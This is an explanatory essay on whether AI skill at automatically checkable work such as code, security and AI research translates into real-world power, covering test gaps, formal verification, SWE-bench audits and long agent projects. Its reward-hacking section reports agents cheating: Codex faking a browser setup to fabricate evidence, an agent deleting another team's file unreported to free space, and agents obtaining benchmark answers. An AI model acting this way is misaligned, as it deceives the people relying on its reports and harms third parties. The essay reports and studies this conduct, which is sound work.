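# Software, cyber operations and AI research: does skill in checkable domains give AI power in the world?

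## What is the closed-domain argument, and why is software the main reply?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training makes whatever scored well more likely. The method works best where a computer can do the grading. Its first famous results came in games, and since 2024 AI companies have used it to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, far better at mathematics and programming.

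Here, a *closed domain* is a field with fixed rules in which a computer can both run the attempts and score them. The *closed-domain argument* is the claim that AI becomes superhuman first in closed domains, and that superiority there gives little power anywhere else. The best chess program, for example, matters little to anyone who does not play chess. The main reply is that a computer can also score program code, and that code runs payment systems, power grids and the AI companies themselves.

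### Attempt, score, adjust, repeat

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, shows the method in its simplest form. It started with only the rules of chess. It played against itself, and the rules determined who won. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the program's network, the numbers that determine how it plays, to favour the kind of play that wins. According to *AlphaZero just wants to play* (2018), the program made beginner's mistakes at first but after four hours beat Stockfish, a leading chess program of the older kind, though some people objected to the hardware and the rules of the match.

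Language models can train on code in much the same way. Suppose a programming exercise comes with tests, which are small programs that run the code on known cases and check the results. The model writes, say, ten solutions. Two pass every test and score 1, and the other eight score 0, so the average is 0.2. In a common version of the method, the training weights each attempt by its distance from that average, making the choices in the two passing solutions more probable, with a weight of 0.8, and the choices in the failing ones less probable, with a weight of 0.2. Training then moves to the next exercise without anyone reading the solutions. If all ten solutions fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the exercises have to be ones it can solve at least occasionally.

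In a review of the year, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounts that OpenAI started the trend of training language models with automatic rewards in September 2024 with its o1 model, and that nearly every other major lab followed. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, described this as the new standard stage of training, typically using mathematics and code puzzles. Code is therefore already like chess in that AI can be trained on it with automatic rewards.

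### Which tasks a computer can score

Karpathy's *Verifiability*, a short post of November 2025, gives three conditions a task must meet for an AI system to practise it. The task must be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can grade each attempt. Karpathy contrasts this with the computing of the 1980s, which took over work such as bookkeeping and typing because people could write down the steps. A neural network doesn't need written steps if something can check the outcome. Tasks that fail the conditions have to improve through imitation or lucky spillover from tasks that meet them, and Karpathy expects strategic work and work that needs real-world context to lag.

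Jason Wei, also an AI researcher, gives a longer list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Others are harder to check: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), a check takes seconds (fast), many checks can run at once (scalable), the score closely tracks real quality (low noise), and solutions can be ranked by quality, not just marked pass or fail (continuous reward).

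The table applies both lists to three kinds of work, with Karpathy's conditions at the top and Wei's properties below them.

| | Chess | A coding task with tests | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable | Yes: set up the board again | Yes: restore the original files | No: lost money and lost customers stay lost |
| Efficient | Thousands of games at once | Many runs at once | One attempt, lasting years |
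| Rewardable | The rules give the result | The tests give the result | Accounts give a figure, long after the decision |
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees who won | Everyone agrees what passed, fewer agree what is well built | Owners, staff and customers want different things |
| Fast | Immediate once the game ends | Seconds or minutes | Quarters or years |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low noise | Perfect: winning is the whole aim | As good as the tests | Poor: luck and the market swamp skill |
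| Continuous reward | Yes, by averaging over many games | Yes, by counting the tests passed | Yes, in money |

A task is *checkable* if a computer can score its result automatically, quickly and cheaply. Chess and the coding task both qualify. Running a company does not, although money gives it a finer scale than either. Code differs from chess mostly in the row on noise. In chess the score and the goal are the same thing, but a software test only stands in for the goal, which is software that does what people need. Wei observes that a team of engineers takes years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The example illustrates the gap between test and goal, perhaps by accident, because a layperson can see that the pictures load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

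### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the closed-domain argument has four premises.

1. AI becomes superhuman first at checkable tasks, because training on automatic scores works best there.
2. Checkable tasks lie in closed domains, such as chess.
3. A domain that a computer can check from the inside also has its effects inside the computer, so winning there changes little in the world.
4. Skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to the work that does give power, such as running companies or doing experiments, where feedback is slow and costly.

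*Conclusion:* early superhuman AI will have little power in the world.

The claim that AI masters easily checked tasks first has decent support, though less than it seems to have. Wei points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without most of the five properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers have largely measured what was easy to measure, so the record of solved benchmarks is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving at everything else.

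Chess is good evidence for the premise about effects. The grandmaster Daniel King expected AlphaZero to change chess theory and the professional game, according to *AlphaZero just wants to play*. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that players took inspiration from AlphaZero and pushed their edge pawns a little more often, but mostly still play at a similar strength and in a similar style. If a superhuman player barely changed how people play chess, it is hard to see how it could have affected much outside the game.

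Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, illustrated the premise about carrying over with the example of a rocket. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design one very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader replied that engineers put up skyscrapers of new design without first watching prototypes collapse, because they can rely on past data and simulation instead. Both examples are sound, which suggests that the need for physical tests varies widely between fields.

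### The sceptical case: AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed statement of the sceptical side. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Their argument is broader than the one above and doesn't follow its four steps. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their layouts around production lines, about forty years after Edison's first central power station.

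Narayanan and Kapoor think chess gives misleading intuitions about AI because few real tasks are like it. Machines easily beat people at chess because speed of calculation matters so much there, and a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Where superhuman speed does matter in real tasks, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other areas, much of the outcome is chance that no amount of skill can predict, and trained people already perform near the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interest.

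Their comparison of AlphaZero with self-driving cars bears more directly on closed domains. Both improved through a loop in which better performance yields better data, which in turn improves performance. This took AlphaZero hours but took the cars more than two decades, because each round required driving on real roads, and nobody could responsibly increase the driving a thousandfold until the previous round had proved safe.

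The argument rests on a distinction between intelligence and power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have almost the same brains as people in the Stone Age but vastly more power, because of their tools and knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the same distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

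The distinction is sound, but it does not obviously help the closed-domain argument. If power depends more on tools and position than on broad intelligence, a system with one narrow skill and the right tools for using it could have a lot of power.

### What software changes

Even if AI gets good first at what a computer can score, software is a counterexample to the third premise, that a domain checked inside a computer must have its effects there. A chess move affects only the game, but a program that passes its tests on a developer's machine can be the same file, bit for bit, that later approves loans or opens a valve. *Leverage* here means the size of the effect that work inside a computer can have in the world. Chess is checkable but has almost no leverage, while running a large company has plenty but is barely checkable. Some code is both checkable and high in leverage, which the closed-domain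 argument doesn't account for.

Code affects the world in three ways. The most ordinary is that it runs the systems people depend on. A modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Anyone who can write and change such code well and cheaply can change what those systems do, at least where the owners agree.

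Another route is to break into other people's systems. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. A *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw from the machines where it is installed. Much of this work is fully checkable, since a computer can check immediately whether an attempt opened a protected file. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker arrives. Their analysis excludes military AI, which is a large omission when the subject is breaking into systems.

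The remaining route is AI development itself. AI systems are software, the people who build them spend much of their time writing code and running experiments on computers, and a system that does this work well might help to make a better one. That would matter even if coding had no other use, because the improved system might be good at more than coding. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, also suggests that an AI that becomes extremely good at programming may pick up general habits of planning and self-correction, and then advance quickly in other fields with little feedback from those fields. This is a separate reply, against the premise that skill does not carry over, and the case for software does not depend on it.

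### The sceptic's two rejoinders

A sceptic can accept all three routes and still object that code has no effect until people decide to install and run it. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI has compressed only the middle layer. The objection is strongest for ordinary business software. It is weaker for cyber operations and AI research, because an intruder does not need the target's approval and an AI lab can decide for itself to use its own model.

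The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters will set the pace, however cautious hospitals and courts are. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution having arranged it. AI labs face few barriers to adopting their own models, so automated AI research could advance faster than everything else; the group calls this the main disagreement. It also sees no reason why ability in any field should be limited to the human level. In forecasting, it points out, the best human performance has kept rising since the 1980s, from professional pundits to a small group of unusually accurate forecasters and then to teams of them. The group concedes that industrial uses face higher barriers, especially where somebody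 has to build robots and refit factories.

The two camps later discussed their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), and turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Both also thought that unless AI can do virtually everything people do, automating one part of AI research would just make another part the bottleneck. They disagree about whether fully automated AI research would then take off or would stall for lack of things from outside the lab, such as real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself in this way.

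The other rejoinder is that a score covers only part of what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the part it leaves out is usually the important one. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals do. Their best example is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its good results in the checks partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Similarly, code can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail on a case they didn't anticipate.

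## How much of software quality can be checked automatically?

The weakest automatic check on software takes a second and rules out little more than typos, while the strongest is a mathematical proof that covers every input. Each check compares the program with the grammar of a programming language, a list of expected answers, an older program, or a written statement of what the program should do. A check can't be better than the thing it compares the program with, and for most software nobody has written a full statement of what it should do.

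### Five kinds of check

A programmer writing a small function to check whether a year is a leap year might forget the rule about centuries, by which 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. The function would then return true for every multiple of four.

The weakest check is compiling. A compiler translates the code into instructions for the machine and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, for example by dividing a number by a name. The faulty function compiles without an error because it follows those rules, even though it does a slightly different job from the one intended.

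The next kind of check is a set of example tests, such as checking that the function identifies 2024 as a leap year and 2023 as a common year. The faulty function passes both. A test for 1900 would catch the mistake, but someone who forgot the century rule while writing the code will probably forget it while writing the tests.

Randomised tests don't depend on anyone thinking of 1900. A program generates thousands of inputs and runs the code on all of them. The faulty function is wrong for three years in every 400, so the chance that a thousand random years all miss the error is about one in 1,900. But something has to supply the right answer for each random year. Random tests therefore often check only general properties, such as that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original or that the program never crashes (programmers call this kind *fuzzing*). Fuzzing would miss this error,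 because the faulty function gives a wrong answer without crashing.

If a trusted older program exists, its outputs can serve as the correct answers for testing a new one. A computer runs both programs on the same random inputs and reports every difference in their outputs. This works very well for rewriting existing software, and it is one reason AI can now rebuild large programs. New software has no older program to compare with, and a rewrite checked this way inherits the older program's mistakes.

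Formal verification, the strongest of the five, is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its *specification*, a statement of what the program should do, on all inputs covered. For leap years, the specification could be "yes exactly when 4 divides the year and 100 does not, or when 400 divides it". Nobody can prove that the faulty function meets this specification, because it gives the wrong answer for 1900. A proof for the corrected function covers every year. The corrected function could still give a user the wrong answer. Britain kept the older calendar until 1752, so 1700 was a leap year there, and a program for family historians needs a different specification.

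### What a clean run of random tests shows

There is a simple formula for how much confidence random tests give. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw *N* inputs of that kind independently. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

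If (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, then taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

After 1,000 passed tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, and after a million it is about three in a million. Bounds this low are enough for much everyday software.

The same formula works for hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Such a low failure rate can be a reasonable target for widely used software, because even at one failure per billion hours, a million devices running day and night would have a failure about every six weeks. Strictly, the count restarts from zero whenever somebody changes the code.

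Heavy random testing can still achieve a lot. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes Centaur, a processor company that kept about a thousand machines generating and running tests for some twenty designers and twenty test engineers. Its engineers did not review each other's code by default, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. A processor has a detailed manual to test against, which most software lacks, but Luu reports that the approach also worked on every kind of software that people had said it couldn't handle. If that is right, most software companies could catch far more bugs through testing than they do now, and AI makes the extra testing cheaper.

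The formula assumes that the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests, and that assumption fails in security. A program might crash only when eight particular bytes of a file hold one particular value, out of about 18 billion billion possible values. At a billion random tests a second, running that many tests would take nearly 600 years, and testers would report a very low failure rate. An attacker who reads the code can find the value and send it every time, so the failure rate for the attacker's inputs is 100%. Practical fuzzing tools do better than blind guessing because they track which parts of the code each input reaches and vary the promising inputs. But no number of passed tests can establish a limit on what someone can do by choosing inputs deliberately.

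### How often code that passes its tests is wrong

The best evidence on ordinary tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI *agent* (a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself) receives a bug report and the project's code, then writes a patch. The benchmark checks the patch with tests from the developers' own fix, which the agent has not seen. Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-vetted tasks.

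One of those tasks concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to change how Django's escape() function formats text. Another function, urlize(), takes that text and has to reverse the formatting before it processes web addresses. The developers changed both functions, but an agent called Trae changed only escape(), so urlize() still reversed the old format. Trae's patch passed because the tests checked only the output of escape().

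To see how common such gaps are, Li and colleagues made small edits that changed how the developers' correct fixes behaved, then ran the original tests. On 77% of the tasks, at least one altered fix passed every test. They used the altered fixes that passed to write new tests, which lowered the success rates of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found a larger problem. It added tests for lines that the existing tests never ran, and generated plausible wrong patches to find further gaps. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. In one task, 25 patches failed to convert a database password to text, and the original tests missed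 this because they only tried passwords that were already text. The earlier UTBoost (2025) had found 345 wrong patches on SWE-bench but strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks.

The highest figure comes from *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, wrote patches that passed all the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. Patches for only 58.2% of the tasks survived, which means that 134 of the 425 passing patches, nearly a third, did not. The paper describes the drop of 26.8 points as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks.

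The true figure is uncertain, partly because a patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't always wrong. A bug report often leaves details open, and two programmers could reasonably settle them differently. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too specific to the developers' solution, and Li and colleagues screened theirs for the same fault, which may be one reason their numbers are lower. The audits also covered different agents. Still, all three found gaps in tests that competent developers had written for their own projects, so the same tests presumably miss errors in people's code too. A lab that used tests like these to score an AI during training would also reward a fair number of wrong patches as if they were right.

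An obvious remedy is to have AI write better tests. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI does this on 619 tasks, using 82,579 patches that official tests had already sorted into right and wrong. The best set-up, which used GPT-5.6-sol, wrote tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fix in 59.29% of tasks, but it judged every patch correctly in only 9.21% of tasks. It rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches on average, but also about half of the right ones. In one case, the generated test required an error message that the bug report had not specified.

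Luu had a similar experience with test programs that AI wrote with little guidance. They found real and often serious bugs within minutes, but missed basic cases that a hasty human tester would have covered. This weakness may not last. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of tests that separated right patches from wrong ones, its judgements were fully correct about three times as often as before, and it also got better at fixing bugs.

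### Proof becomes cheaper

Formal verification avoids the problem of untested inputs, but until recently it took too much work for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, a 2025 news summary, verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, which works out to about two lines of code per person per working day.

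Proof writing suits AI unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A proof that software meets a given specification can therefore be checked almost as reliably as the result of a chess game.

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs randomised tests on open-source software. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при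 помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically turned existing random tests, which had each tried many inputs, into specifications covering all inputs up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process it found hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let data overflow the memory reserved for it.

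The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification describes. Most of the new project's proofs are weaker and show only that a program doesn't crash, so a library that decoded every picture upside down could satisfy them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees apply to 239 specific ways into the libraries, not to every way another program might call them. Claude went further in at least one case. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, matches its published standard.

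The proofs also assume a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and they concern code for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published end-to-end proof of this kind for a program on x86, which is much more common and harder to model. Software that does several things at once is also difficult to verify. The version of seL4 for processors with several cores remains unverified, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

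A verified program can still fail because of something the proof didn't cover. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ran random tests on a verified version of zlib and found a memory overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run, which the proof didn't cover. Proofs leave out more when software controls equipment. An engineer can prove that a controller sends the right signal to a valve, but the valve may still be rusted shut. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of symbols, and that nobody has such a description of physics, chemistry or biology.

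### Writing down what the software should do

A proof can also be sound while the specification is wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the company Cryspen, reports such an error in Cryspen's verified library for ML-KEM, an encryption method. The error was in the first version of the specification, from August 2024. By this account, the developers had also told the proof system to assume that the code matched the specification, so the mismatch between the two went unnoticed.

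Specifications more often leave something out than get something wrong. One SWE-bench task concerns a chart program that cut off part of a plot because it computed the plot's bounding box wrongly. A correct specification says that every point lies inside the box and that each side of the box touches at least one point. Without the second requirement, a computer could prove that a program meets the specification even if its box is far too large.

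To measure how much this matters, Ma and colleagues had an AI agent write a formal specification for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the developers' fix in view. A proof then had to show that a version of the fix met the specification, and the original buggy code had to fail it. Other AI agents tried to break each specification, either by finding correct behaviour that it ruled out or by writing bad code that it let through. The pipeline also compared each verified version with the developers' actual fix on at least 100,000 generated inputs. By the 3/*N* formula, a run with no mismatches limits the disagreement rate to about three in 100,000 for inputs of that kind. Ma and colleagues don't describe the whole chain as a proof, because the link between the verified version and the real code rests on testing and the proofs make assumptions about surrounding code.

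When Opus 4.8 received these specifications, its success rate on the original tests rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. Learning which parts of the code to change explained some of the gain, but not most of it. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the ones that failed usually described some of the functions involved correctly but omitted the others. So the model could write the code and the proof, but had trouble stating everything that the bug report implied. The good specifications came from an agent that had seen the answer, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the model, although developers don't normally have the answer in advance either. Kleppmann, who is optimistic about proofs, likewise expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification.

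Security suffers most from unstated requirements. Suppose an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice. Nothing crashes, and every function does what its programmer intended. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls behaviour that conflicts with software's implicit rules a logic bug, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. The paper tests four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A model that has read a great deal of code can often guess that a shop should pay each refund only once. That guess is useful, but someone has to confirm that it matches what the owner wants.

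Maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later, is also hard to check, because the problems appear months or years afterwards. Some tools look for warning signs such as tangled logic. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) applied two of these tools to patches that had passed their tests, and also measured processor time and memory. They compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek, on tasks that both models had solved. The newer models solved more tasks overall, but their patches showed no consistent improvement on any of these measures. This fits the idea that AI improves at what the tests measure. The evidence is weak, though, because one of the tools, a security and quality scanner, found no difference between the two patches on most tasks, and the prompts asked the models only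 to fix the bug.

Whether anybody wanted the software is even harder to check automatically. The closest substitute is to release it and watch what happens. At Luu's company, AI agents turn customers' support requests into proposed fixes, and a person reviews each one. So far, none of the reported bugs has turned out to be false. The agents also try to add a test for each fault. In effect, customers' complaints become the specification, but only after the faults have reached them.

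### Passing the check without doing the task

When a check doesn't measure exactly what the task requires, a model can sometimes score well without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named a plausible change, and when Luu asked for evidence, it produced a convincing video of the software working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser set-up to fake the failure.

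The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models released in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. An automatic check that measured only free space would have scored this run highly.

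Cheating also distorts the benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of past evaluations and found that some agents on SWE-bench Verified had obtained the answer instead of working it out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

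All the leading labs train on automatic scores, and some of their models rarely cheat, which suggests that this training doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. Even rare cheating is a problem at scale. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that completes a thousand tasks a day cheats on about eight of them, and the scores for those eight don't show that anything is wrong. Hidden tests help, as does removing the project's later history so that an agent can't look up the fix. Formal proofs also prevent some kinds of cheating, but a model that writes its own specification can make it so weak that almost any program satisfies it.

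### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for trustworthy AI-written software rests on the idea that checking work is generally easier than doing it, as it is with sudoku. The standard counterexample is checking whether a program will eventually stop. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

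Defenders of the idea answer that a buyer can reject code that is too obscure to follow, or ask for evidence that it is correct. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer supplies the primes, the check is quick. A formal proof makes code easier to check in the same way. This answer is weaker when the programmer wants to hide something, because code that looks simple can still contain a trick. The fact that people rarely find such tricks isn't reassuring, because the best ones would go unnoticed.

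Both sides are right about different claims. A single input that triggers a flaw is enough to show that the flaw exists, and a computer can confirm it in seconds. Showing that a program has no flaws requires ruling out every input that could trigger one, which testing can't do for any program of realistic size. An intruder needs to find only one flaw, while the system's owner has to show there are none and needs a specification that covers everything an intruder might want. Breaking into software is therefore easier to check than securing it, and so easier for AI to practise. Proofs like those for the 123 libraries give defenders an equally reliable score to train against, though so far mostly for crashes and memory errors.

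## What can AI build when the result is cheap to check?

Given an existing program to copy and a thorough set of tests, AI agents can now finish software projects that would have taken a team of programmers a year. The agents still make many mistakes, but the tests expose most of them in time for the agents to fix them. Agents do much worse at work of similar length when nothing shows them their mistakes.

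### The test-and-fix loop

An agent on a large project starts with a set of tests, which it may have to write itself. It runs the program against them, picks a failure, changes the code and runs the tests again. It can repeat this thousands of times, and many copies of the agent can work on different failures at once.

Tests can make a long project far more likely to succeed, even if the agent doing it is no more skilled. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checking, the chance that the whole project is free of mistakes is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Now suppose that tests catch every mistake and the agent can try each step up to three times. A step then fails only if all three attempts go wrong, which happens once in a million times, so the project succeeds 99.9% of the time.

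The result depends heavily on how many mistakes the tests catch. If they miss one in ten, the finished project contains about one hidden fault on average, and the chance that it contains none falls to a little over a third. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood a step will often misunderstand it again.

### Time horizons

The usual measure of how large a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled programmers to do most of the tasks against the clock, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

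*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and *b* = 1, for example, the model succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks and 90% of the time on tasks of about four and a half hours.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR's programmers come to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a newcomer two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

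At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

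In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate. The result is near the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January.

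### Greenblatt's large projects

METR's tasks have automatic scores, but an agent can't always check its own work against them as it goes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that being able to do so makes an enormous difference. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four, and thinks well over 100 is plausible.

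Greenblatt gave a team of agents two software projects, each of which would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He wrote guidance for an hour or two, then left the agents mostly alone, apart from reminders to keep going and clean up their code. They did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but left bugs and missing features. In the other, they were on course to build something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code quality was low in both. At most, by these figures, the agents did about a third of a project (twelve months of work out of three years), which is still far more than AI's roughly 12-hour time horizon at that point would suggest.

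When a result is easy to check, developers can use automatic scores to train a model, and the model can use them to correct its mistakes as it works. Greenblatt thinks most of AI's advantage on checkable tasks disappears when an agent can't check its own work, even if its developers could still score that work in training. If so, training on automatic scores explains only part of the advantage, and a model with no extra training would also do better wherever it can see its mistakes.

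Greenblatt also expects the horizon on these tasks to grow faster and faster. An agent that noticed and repaired every mistake could keep working indefinitely, so past some point each doubling should be easier than the one before.

### Rewriting existing programs

Companies have since used agents this way on software that people depend on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar move for the software that runs sessions, tools and calls to AI models for Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. A smaller project, vinext, rebuilt most of the programming interface of Next.js, a toolkit for websites, according to *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* (sysdesign-wiki).

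| | Bun | Copilot agent software | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | 94% of the Next.js 16 interface |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | About a week |
| Cost of using the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | About $1,100 |
| People | One engineer supervising | One lead engineer, with teammates building connections and reviewing | One engineer |
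| Automatic check | The old program's tests, with over a million individual checks | Automated tests | More than 2,000 tests |

Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing the Zig version. About three hours of discussion with Claude produced a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and a trial on three files followed. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked through all 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

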